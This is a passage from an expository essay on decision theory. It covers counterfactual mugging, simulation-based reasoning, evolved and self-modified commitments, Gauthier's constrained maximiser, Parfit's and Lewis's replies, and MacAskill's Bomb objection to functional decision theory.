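It therefore pays if c × w is more than 0.01. This can work for an agent born into the problem, but not for an ordinary causal decision theorist, because paying in this world causes nothing in the other. It also does not extend easily to a digit of π that the agent already knows. Stastny considers it nonsensical to care about worlds in which mathematics is different, though there might be a possible world where the predictor bet on the opposite value of the digit. A commenter proposed treating the matter as a negotiation, in which an agent that knows a digit is odd can bargain with one that does not know. The agent that does not know has reason to consider the interests of one that finds the digit even.

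The agent could also reject its old decision theory and adopt an updateless one directly. The new theory would cover every problem the agent might be born into, but the agent must still choose a prior and decide which mathematical facts to treat as unsettled. Stastny finds no compelling reason for an agent to ignore mathematical facts it knew from the start. If it already knows that the predictor could never have owed it anything, keeping its $100 seems to be the winning choice.

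Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that a decision rule should not be faulted if it leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejected this principle after examining what it would imply for other disputes in decision theory.

### Suspecting that one is the predictor's simulation

Stastny's remaining motivation is the suspicion that the predictor is simulating the agent to make her forecast. Unlike the others, it can give a causal decision theorist born into the problem a reason to change his choice.

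In Newcomb's problem, let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box for the real agent. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. For a causal decision theorist that cares about the real agent's money, the gain from one-boxing is

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

This is $499,500 if s is one half, and positive whenever s exceeds about one in a thousand. In counterfactual mugging, an agent asked for $100 might be the real agent after tails or a simulation after heads. If it considers these equally likely, paying is worth $4,950, just as it was before the toss. But the predictor would then have to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, which conflicts with the assumption that she is honest.

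It is harder to say what s should be if the predictor only sometimes runs a simulation. Suppose she tosses a coin. On heads, she fills box B or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only box B. Her forecasts are then right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should divide its belief in such cases:

- "Thirding" gives equal probability to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation after tails, so s is one third.
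- "Halfing" keeps heads and tails equally likely and divides the probability of tails between the real agent and the simulation, so s is one quarter.

With the usual prizes, thirding and halfing both lead a causal decision theorist to take one box. If the hidden prize is only $2,500, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625 to an agent that fixes its policy beforehand. An agent that starts from thirding and uses causal decision theory also takes one box, because doing so appears to gain $167. Under halfing, one-boxing appears to lose $125, so the agent takes both boxes.

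*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that a generalised form of thirding makes the best advance policy acceptable to CDT, provided everyone else's behaviour changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes. The result does not require the predictor to run literal simulations.

However, a CDT agent may also accept worse policies. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her identical twin. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The twin takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, then chooses twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, the twin acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, then made the majority choice with probability 5/6 and the opposite choice otherwise.

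| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Average payoff | Acceptable to CDT with these beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 (the worst possible) | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 (the best possible) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

CDT permits the worst policy because it evaluates only changes to one of Dorothea's choices, with the rest of her policy held fixed. At 0.36, both acts look equally good. If she already expects to follow this policy, her beliefs about simulations give her no reason to leave it.

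The theorem also has to allow for copies whose circumstances visibly differ. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can see which twin she is. For causal reasoning to lead her to the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, she must still give some probability to being part of her twin's deliberation, which is harder to believe than that a predictor is simulating her exact situation. In some problems where other people's behaviour jumps at some value of the agent's policy, no reasonable beliefs of this kind would work.

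Stastny raises further difficulties. A predictor who wants to save computing power may run only a rough simulation, which might choose differently from the original. She may also change what the simulation wants, for example by simulating a version of a paperclip-wanting agent that wants staplers but reasons in the same way. She could still learn what she needs to know from the simulation's choice, but the simulation would have no causal reason to help an agent that makes paperclips. Finally, some combinations of decision theories and rules for forming beliefs about one's own location lead agents to accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money.

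### Whether selection favours what a creature would have committed to

A participant in an online discussion claimed that evolution selects creatures that follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to at birth. Her example is revenge. She compares it to seeing that a transparent box is empty and taking only that box, to spite the predictor by proving the prediction wrong. The agent gives up a sure $1,000, but a predictor who knew the agent would do this might have filled the box. Similarly, people who retaliate at a loss may have deterred other attacks.

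The claim has some support, because selection acts on how a creature behaves over its whole life. But that selection took place in its ancestors' environment, which may differ from its own. In the earlier example of animals competing for food, always fighting is better than yielding only if challengers recognise fighters more than a third of the time. Suppose the forest becomes so dense that challengers recognise only one fighter in five. Fighters now lose 2.4 offspring on average, compared with 2 for animals that yield. If an animal born there could choose its policy at birth, it would commit to yielding, but it still inherits its ancestors' anger.

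Selection also depends only on outcomes that actually occur. Suppose a predictor plays counterfactual mugging with a whole population, for food instead of money. If she tosses a separate coin for each creature, about half of those disposed to hand over food will receive a hundred times what the others give up, so the disposition will spread. If she tosses one coin for everybody, it lands tails, and she never returns, every creature with the disposition will lose food and the disposition will become rarer. In both cases, each creature would have wanted to commit to handing over the food before the toss. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out more generally that an agent may maximise expected utility by an evidential or logical calculation without acquiring more resources than its rivals, so selection may not favour it.

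The original claim was that evolution selects for functional decision theory, under which an agent cooperates with anyone whose choice comes from the same computation. Suppose two unrelated species evolved identical ways of deciding, and their members played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Under functional decision theory, they would cooperate and get 2 each. But if a mutation made one creature defect, the other species would go on cooperating, so the mutant would get 3 and its gene would spread. In a family, the same mutation would often appear in both players, which is why cooperation between relatives can last. After another participant raised the difference between genetic and functional copies, the claim's proponent agreed that functional decision theory was not exactly the right description. She suggested that relatives probably cooperate because they share the goal of spreading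 their genes, rather than because their choices are correlated.

A successful disposition may also be much narrower than a general rule. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that evolution could make people resist blackmail by making them proud or vengeful, while leaving them causal decision theorists. A sufficiently proud man would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her. Similarly, suppose two cloned prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, but if only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences has good reason to stay silent. If the clone stays silent, his own silence makes the total two years instead of ten, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way.

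Schwarz says that an agent like this would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which practically never arises in a world like ours. Its inherited feelings would therefore lead it to act as a general updateless rule requires where blackmailers are common, but not when it meets an unfamiliar predictor. This may be why many people would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem but take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

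Martín Soto reaches a similar conclusion about people. He regards them as collections of heuristics that selection has produced, and thinks selection is very unlikely to produce complete updatelessness, although it has produced local versions such as the desire for retribution. He thinks real agents are closer to a system in which a small, slow-learning part recommends policies and a larger part carries them out. Such a system could keep a commitment for a long time and then give it up, whereas a completely updateless agent would never change the prior on which its commitments are based.

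Three conditions make selection more likely to favour the policies a creature would have committed to: its ancestors often met the same problem, others could respond to its disposition, and one individual's luck did not depend on another's. Even then, selection favours what produces descendants, which may not be what the creature wants.

### When existence depends on a prediction

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, by the forum writer HonoreDB, describes a problem that nobody could prepare for. A person may take only box B, or both box A and box B. Each box holds $100. A trustworthy being tells him that he owes his existence to a god called Prometheus, who examined blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take just box B in this situation.

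Suppose Prometheus is right 99% of the time, and the person values existing at E dollars, compared with zero for never existing. From a standpoint before Prometheus's decision, the two policies are worth:

taking one box: 0.99 × (E + $100)
taking both: 0.01 × (E + $200)

One-boxing is better by 0.98 × E + $97, so if this is the right standpoint, anyone who is glad to exist should prefer that policy.

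But the person already exists by the time he hears about Prometheus. Taking both boxes brings him $200 instead of $100 and cannot make him vanish. CDT and EDT both treat his existence as given, as they do a visible million dollars in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If Prometheus examined 1,000 blueprints, half of them for one-boxers, he created 495 one-boxers and 5 two-boxers. A person can infer from his own existence that he is probably a one-boxer, but if he takes both boxes, he learns only that he is one of the five two-boxers.

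A person who might one day face transparent boxes can commit himself before the predictor examines him, but a person created by Prometheus cannot commit himself before he exists. Neither son of CDT nor son of EDT would take one box from Prometheus, because each was certain that it existed when it rewrote itself. An updateless agent would take one box only if its prior still gave some probability to its never existing. Some people may reject this calculation because they would hate to cease existing but do not mind never having existed.

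One reader imagined a more extreme case in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. The reader would take the million, but an agent that valued its existence enough and judged policies from a point before its creation would mutilate itself.

HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors had children, so perhaps anyone who takes one box should try to have as many children as possible, even by cheating or violence. HonoreDB asks readers to refute this conclusion.

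Several readers replied that a person already exists, so his parents certainly had children whatever he does now. HonoreDB answered that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in the transparent version, so anyone who takes one box there cannot use it. A better reply is that Prometheus responds to a forecast of what a particular person will do, while natural selection involves no forecast of his decision. Another reader compared the argument to the tobacco companies' story. Virtuous behaviour might be a sign of genes that made a person less likely to be born, but choosing to behave virtuously does not give him those genes. A decision theory that recommends smoking in that story can therefore recommend virtue here.

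Schwarz describes a harder case, in which the earlier decision came from the same rule. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so functional decision theory tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that agents who follow the theory have much worse lives in this case than causal decision theorists. His comparison takes the father's decision as given. If the father had also been a causal decision theorist, he would have avoided having children, and the son would not exist.

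Readers also noticed that a person might be Prometheus's simulation. If Prometheus created a conscious simulation of each person to see what that person would choose, the simulation would have a causal reason to take one box. Natural selection doesn't simulate individuals this way, so this argument gives nobody a reason to have more children.

### What a causal reasoner would do with inherited commitments

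If an evolved or trained agent reasons causally when it redesigns itself, then once it can edit the dispositions it started with, it will judge each one by the future effects of keeping it and ignore how it arose.

| Condition | What the agent does with the commitment |
|---|---|
| Others will respond to the edited agent, and the benefit exceeds the cost of sometimes having to act on the commitment | Keeps it |
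| The same is true in situations that the commitment does not yet cover | Extends it |
| Others have already responded, or cannot detect its removal | Removes it, unless the agent values it for its own sake |

Suppose an animal always fights for its food, and challengers recognise fighters half the time by some visible sign, so a fighter loses 1.5 offspring on average. If the animal could remove its anger but keep the sign, it would lose only 1, because it would yield whenever a challenger failed to recognise the sign. But if all challengers discovered the change, it would yield every time and lose 2. If the probability of discovery is d, its expected loss after the change is 1 + d, so it should remove its anger if d is less than one half and keep it if d is more. Natural selection involves no such calculation for an individual, but it can favour mimics, which show the sign without the anger,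 when they happen to arise.

The answer may be different if the animal values revenge. If it judges an edit to itself by its present preferences, and foresees how the edit would change its behaviour, it will count the loss of future revenge against the edit. The same applies to a person who values keeping promises and is offered a way to stop feeling guilty about breaking them. That person has no such reason to keep a reflex they do not value. An inherited commitment's survival can therefore depend on whether it is a habit or a desire, even if both had produced the same behaviour until then.

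An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can edit its own code will extend its commitments when it expects new kinds of predictor to read the edited code. For example, if its anger already protects it against theft, it might add a policy of refusing blackmail, or of taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. The new policy will have the same limits as "son of CDT", the agent that a CDT agent would modify itself to become, so it will not apply to predictions that the edit cannot affect.

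The agent will also remove useful commitments whose benefits lie in the past. Suppose the man whose genes incline him to take one box, and whose predictor read them at birth, gains the ability to edit himself at nineteen. The contents of box B are already fixed, so he reasons causally that the tendency can only lose him $1,000, and he removes it. A perfect predictor would have foreseen this from his genes and left box B empty, so he ends up with $1,000. A brother with the same inclination but no ability to edit himself would get $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner who did not yet know what was in box B would keep the tendency, because removing it would be a sign that the box was empty.

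A trained agent's choice depends in the same way on how it judges edits. Training could teach a model to take one box but leave it reasoning causally about changes to its own code. It would then remove the habit in the cases where the table lists removal as the recommended choice. A model trained to reason evidentially in general would judge the edit evidentially too. For now, developers usually control such changes, and the experiment with Kimi suggests that fairly brief further training can move a model's stated views from one theory towards the other.

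## Whether a disposition worth having makes its acts rational

Someone who inherits a tendency to take one box in Newcomb's problem will leave $1,000 behind, as will a program that wrote the tendency into its own code or a language model that learned it in training. Most philosophers agree that the tendency can be worth having, but they disagree about whether acting on it is rational. They therefore also disagree about whether evolution, self-modification and training can make an agent more rational or only better rewarded.

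### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people who care only about their own utility have reason to keep their agreements. He compared two kinds of people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself, so he defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone he recognises as a constrained maximiser, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which kind they are.

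Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for his own kind and loses by it. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used in earlier examples, the averages are:

constrained maximiser: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q
straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2 × r × q

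Both start from the 1 that mutual defection brings. Cooperation adds 1, being exploited takes 1 away, and exploiting somebody adds 2. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if

p / q > 2 + (1 − r) / r

This is Gauthier's condition for evenly spaced payoffs. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward maximisers average 1.2. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than eleven times q.

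The ratio must exceed 2, however common constrained maximisers are. The predictions of Frank, Gilovich and Regan's subjects suggest a ratio of only about 1.5. But the threshold is lower when mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. If that payoff were 2.9 instead of 2, and nine in ten people were constrained maximisers, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that accidental exploitation can happen when only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. He also argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of people who follow fixed rules. The formula takes r as given, but r would depend on everyone's decisions if they all chose a disposition at once. This seriously limits an argument about rational choice, but it matters less for evolution, where individuals inherit their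 dispositions from a population that already has a certain mix of them.

Gauthier also left open how people could constrain their own future choices, as *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out. A program that can edit its own code can constrain its future choices by changing that code.

So far the argument concerns which disposition to acquire. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier held that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility a person can practically attain, and he further held that once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. If this is right, the hitchhiker who made himself into someone who pays his driver is rational when he pays.

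### When a useful disposition becomes harmful

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that acting on it must then be rational. In his main example, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats no longer work and that the man can't call the police, so he will soon leave. Meanwhile the man acts irrationally, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

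Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber, so they are rational on any view. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they still result from a disposition that is good for the man to have, so Gauthier's principle counts them as rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, since the man is defeating his own aims.

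Gauthier restricted the principle. Parfit tests the possible restrictions with a case in which two people on a desert island can each see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, and the other makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

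| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent … | Refusing to hand over the coconut | Keeping a promise he could secretly break |
|---|---|---|
| acquired it because he reasonably expected to benefit | Rational | Rational |
| still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | Rational if, for example, it once saved his life | Rational if he has gained enough from being trustworthy |
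| has reason to believe that having it now makes his life go better | Irrational | Irrational, unless he is also negotiating a new agreement |

Gauthier began with the principle in the top row and later moved to the one in the middle. Parfit objects that a past benefit is no reason to die for a coconut, especially if a rescue party has just landed and the man could soon be free. By Gauthier's own standard, the man should now get rid of the disposition if he can, so it is odd to call acting on it rational. The principle in the bottom row avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping promises, as Gauthier's argument was meant to do. Trustworthiness helps people while they are making an agreement, but it is often only a disadvantage when they have to keep it.

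One-boxing would also be irrational, by the standard in the bottom row, for a program that had rewritten itself to one-box. Its disposition was useful until the predictor filled the boxes, but after that it costs the program $1,000. Parfit doesn't accept inability to act otherwise as a defence for people, though one might offer it for the program. If only a man's own dispositions stop him from handing over the coconut, their strength may excuse him, but it doesn't make his refusal rational.

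Gauthier also argued that people benefit from believing his theory. In his view, someone who thought nuclear retaliation irrational could not sincerely intend to retaliate, and so could not deter an attack. Parfit answers that a useful belief may be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, they would benefit from the belief, but it would still be false. Parfit also cites Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument. That argument started from the standard theory of self-interest and claimed that, under this theory, people should adopt Gauthier's instead. Kagan objects that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe are not evidence for anything.

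David Lewis had already argued that, in the case of deterrence, it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention, and the acts are unwelcome side effects.

This answer works well for the drugged man, whose behaviour the robber does not need to foresee in any detail. It works less well when somebody predicts the act itself. A perfect predictor will fill box B only for an agent that will take only that box, so an agent cannot have the benefit without performing the act. Parfit could still say that the act does not cause the benefit, but he would then be taking the causal side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

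By 2013 Gauthier had given up the idea of maximisers who constrain themselves. He proposed instead that rational people aim together at outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

### Why the one-boxers are richer

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers had no choice about whether to get a million, because box B was already empty when they chose. He writes that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", a point he takes from Gibbard and Harper, who said that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

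Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. Suppose a predictor announces that she will fill box B only for people she expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard.

- If taking one box is the irrational choice, she fills the box for one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, which makes it the rational choice.
- If taking both is irrational, she fills the box for two-boxers, which makes taking both rational.
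- If the two choices are equally good, neither is irrational and box B is always empty. Taking both is then better by $1,000, so they are not equally good.

Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist. An evidential decision theorist can therefore deny that predictors reward irrationality, except by surprise, while a causal decision theorist can still say that they do. Lewis, a two-boxer, regretfully calls this a standoff.

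His proof works only if the contents of box B are hidden. In the transparent version, EDT recommends taking both boxes once the agent sees the million, so a predictor who fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind rewards a choice that is irrational according to EDT. Evidential decision theorists who defend taking both boxes there have to rely on Lewis's excuse.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers causal decision theorists a different answer, through a debate between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, rather than how much she ends up with. Suppose each plays 100 times against a perfect predictor. Erica finishes with $100 million and Chloe with $100,000. But compared with what the other choice would have brought at the time, Chloe's choices made her $100,000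 richer in total and Erica's made her $100,000 poorer.

By this measure, a causal decision theorist who turns himself into a one-boxer before the prediction creates a great deal of wealth, and his successor then gives up $1,000 by taking only one box. As on Parfit's view, the self-modification is rational but the one-boxing it leads to is not.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the two-boxers' excuse works only against a theory people already have reason to reject. Everyone knows that choosing alphabetically is a bad rule, so if it succeeds in some strange problem, it is fair to blame the problem. Two-boxers can say something similar about EDT, because it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure in the smoking story. But functional decision theory recommends smoking there, because a gene or lesion does not model anyone's decision. They argue that two-boxers who use the excuse against a theory that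 recommends both smoking and one-boxing are assuming that one-boxing is irrational.

They also compare agents across both problems. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and smoking worth $1,000, an agent that takes one box and smokes expects to earn $979,000 more than a causal decision theorist and $1,000 more than an evidential one. This is strong evidence for being that kind of agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's acts are rational unless average earnings are the test of rationality, which Lewis and Gallow deny.

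### Whether a correct theory should endorse its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct theory of rational choice should not recommend its own replacement. Causal decision theory does recommend this to an agent that expects to meet a predictor. On their account, an agent that follows functional decision theory never needs to bind itself in advance, because it can adopt the best predisposition on the spot.

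They explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336, although neither affects the other. The agent thinks of itself and the predictor's model of it in the same way, so it doesn't matter whether it could have changed itself before the prediction.

Parfit's earlier work offers causal decision theorists a reply. He called a theory directly self-defeating if a person who successfully follows it achieves his aims less well, and indirectly self-defeating if it is worse for him to be disposed to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, CDT is indirectly self-defeating. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, but being disposed to take both costs the agent the million. Parfit thinks this does not refute a theory, because the theory can imply that people should acquire a different disposition without implying that everything they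 do afterwards will be rational.

A theory can also endorse itself without being correct. An agent that chooses options alphabetically endorses its own rule, and son of CDT would keep the policy that loses it $100 million to retro blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares can claim at most that theories which don't endorse themselves are wrong.

Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse what sort of agent to build with what an agent should do once it faces a decision. An engineer in a world full of Newcomb predictors should build one-boxers. But in a world where somebody gave followers of functional decision theory only terrible options, she should build something else, and nobody would conclude that functional decision theory was false. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss Schwarz's hostile world as unfair because it punishes agents for how they decide, but dismissing it does not show that the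 best agent to build always acts rationally.

The philosopher William MacAskill attacks the theory with a case called Bomb. A person must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if Left holds a bomb, he will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected him to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected him to take Right and that the bomb is in Left. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. He is the last person in the universe, so his choice will never influence anyone else.

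Functional decision theory recommends Left because it compares the policies in advance. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left carries a one in 10^24 chance of burning to death. Left is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10^26. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory. He holds that a person who knows for certain the outcome of each act should choose the act with the better outcome, and this person knows that Left will kill him.

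Defenders reply that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. That is true, but it assesses the policy of taking Left, whereas MacAskill was asking about a man who has already found a bomb. MacAskill's principle also awkwardly implies that the hitchhiker should not pay once he is in the city, because he too knows what each act will bring. Anyone who rejects Left in Bomb but thinks paying the driver is rational needs another difference between the cases, such as gratitude or the promise.

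Defenders also cannot dismiss Bomb on the grounds that it will never happen. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, separates the question of ideal rationality from the question of which theory to program into an AI system. Someone who claims to describe ideal rationality must account even for problems that a programmer can ignore because the system would never meet them in practice.

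MacAskill's other main objection concerns the calculators. Suppose one comes from a country where a minus sign marks positive numbers, so it displays −7336 where the other displays 7336. Whether the two run the same calculation seems to depend on how people read the display. If there is often no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, functional decision theory will often give no definite advice. This is a reason to look for a theory that gets similar results using ordinary causation.

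### Resolute, cohesive and policy-based choice

McClennen's resolute chooser carries out his plan even when another act would look better if he considered it afresh. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees that he will abandon certain plans and picks the best of the rest. In the desert, the sophisticated traveller cannot sincerely promise to pay, but the resolute one can, and he keeps his promise without a drug, a deposit or any change to his code. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) compares the resolute chooser with Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who likewise cooperates even in the last round of a game, when he has no future dealings to protect.

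Resolute choice applies only when an agent has already made a plan. An agent that first hears about counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails never planned to hand over $100, so resolute choice gives it no reason to pay.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory removes this limit. It recommends that an agent do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, given its initial beliefs, whether or not it had the chance. The agent that hears about the coin too late should therefore pay, since before the toss it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. Applying the theory still requires specifying the agent's initial beliefs, which is difficult. For the man whose genes a predictor read at birth, it also requires specifying whether the imagined commitment comes before or after the reading. A defender of the theory must also accept that taking Left in Bomb is rational.

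Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory keeps Pearl's causal graphs but adds the agent's policy to the graph. The policy affects what the agent does, and can also affect predictions and simulations of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore takes one box for a causal reason, without having to imagine arithmetic coming out differently. When evaluating policies, the agent ignores observations made at certain times. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that it becomes an advantage when the agent has to give reliable assurances. For example, a traveller can't give a driver a reliable assurance if he will reconsider it once he sees the city.

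This theory's recommendation to an agent that never committed itself depends on when the agent's policy came into existence, a question Barnett takes up. If the policy already existed when the predictor made her forecast, it could have caused the forecast, and the agent should take one box. If the policy came into existence only afterwards, the agent is in the same position as son of CDT facing a predictor who read the old code.

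Another proposal treats updateless theories as accounts of commitment rather than of rational action. It relies on a general commitment that Stastny considers, to do whatever one would earlier have wanted to commit to. "Commitment theory" would work out what this covers, while CDT or EDT would still determine which acts are rational. A person who had made the commitment would take Left in Bomb out of loyalty to their past self, and nobody would have to call this rational.

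The commitment proposal recommends nearly the same acts as functional decision theory, but their disagreement is about more than the word "rational", because they differ over agents that have not yet committed themselves. If a predictor has already read such an agent's code, functional decision theory recommends taking one box, while the commitment proposal recommends taking both because the agent has no commitment to keep. Supporters of the proposal think people lose almost nothing this way, because hardly anybody has predicted them in enough detail to make a difference. A program could lose a great deal, however, if a predictor had read an old backup of it.

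### A hot-tempered herder and a program that refuses to pay

Suppose a herder has inherited a quick temper. Like the animals that always fight for their food, he is better off on average for his disposition, because thieves often recognise hot-tempered herders and leave them alone. Today a thief has failed to recognise his temper, and he would lose less by yielding than by fighting. His temper is a reflex that he can resist, and he doesn't value revenge for its own sake.

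The program had rewritten itself to refuse blackmail before anyone read its code. A researcher has now released his virus by mistake, so the program would lose less by paying than by refusing.

The table adds the agent that hears about counterfactual mugging too late to commit itself.

| View | Agent asked for $100 | Herder | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, Lewis | Should keep the $100 | Should yield | Should pay, though the rewrite was rational |
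| Gauthier's original principle | Has no relevant disposition | Did not acquire his temper for a reason, so the principle does not apply | Should refuse |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Has no plan to carry out | Has no plan to carry out | Should refuse |
| Meacham's cohesive theory | Should hand it over | Depends on what thieves detect | Should refuse |
| Barnett's policy-based theory | Should hand it over, if its policy could affect the forecast | Depends on what thieves detect | Should refuse |
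| Commitment proposal | Has no commitment to keep | Has no commitment to keep | Keeps its commitment by refusing, but not because this is rational |

Under CDT as Parfit and Lewis understand it, how an agent came to have a disposition makes no difference to whether acting on it is rational. The origin matters only to whether anyone acted rationally earlier. The program did when it rewrote itself, but nobody chose the herder's temper. So self-modification can be a rational way to become less rational, and natural selection can produce the same kind of behaviour with no rational choice at any stage.

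How an agent acquired its disposition matters most for Gauthier's original principle and for resolute choice, because both justify an act by an earlier decision. The herder made no such decision. Gauthier's later principle might still cover him, because it depends on whether acquiring a disposition made the agent's life go better, and a temper can benefit someone who never chose it. A model that learned in training to refuse blackmail is in a similar position, since it had no plan to acquire that disposition, though its developers may have had one.

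Meacham and Barnett think that whether the act is rational depends on how other people respond to the disposition. If thieves can often see whether a herder would fight, he would have bound himself in advance to fight, so he should now fight. But thieves may recognise only a feature that runs in hot-tempered families, such as a heavy brow. Resolving to fight would not have given him the brow, and a herder who has it gains nothing by fighting. The brow is like the gene in the smoking story, and he should yield. This doubt does not arise for the program's policy, because the researcher reads the same code that will determine whether the program pays.
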